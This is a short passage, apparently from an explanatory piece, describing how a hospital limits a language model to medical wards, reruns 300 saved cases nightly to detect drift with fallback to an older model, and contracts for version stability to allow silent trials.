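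The hospital therefore uses the language model on medical wards and keeps the old model on surgical wards. It will retest the language model on surgical wards if surgeons start writing their notes earlier. Every night, software reruns 300 saved cases through the language model, and if more answers change than usual, the medical wards go back to the old model until someone finds out why. The contract requires the supplier to keep the tested version running for at least six months after announcing a replacement, which leaves time to run another silent trial and collect the outcomes.
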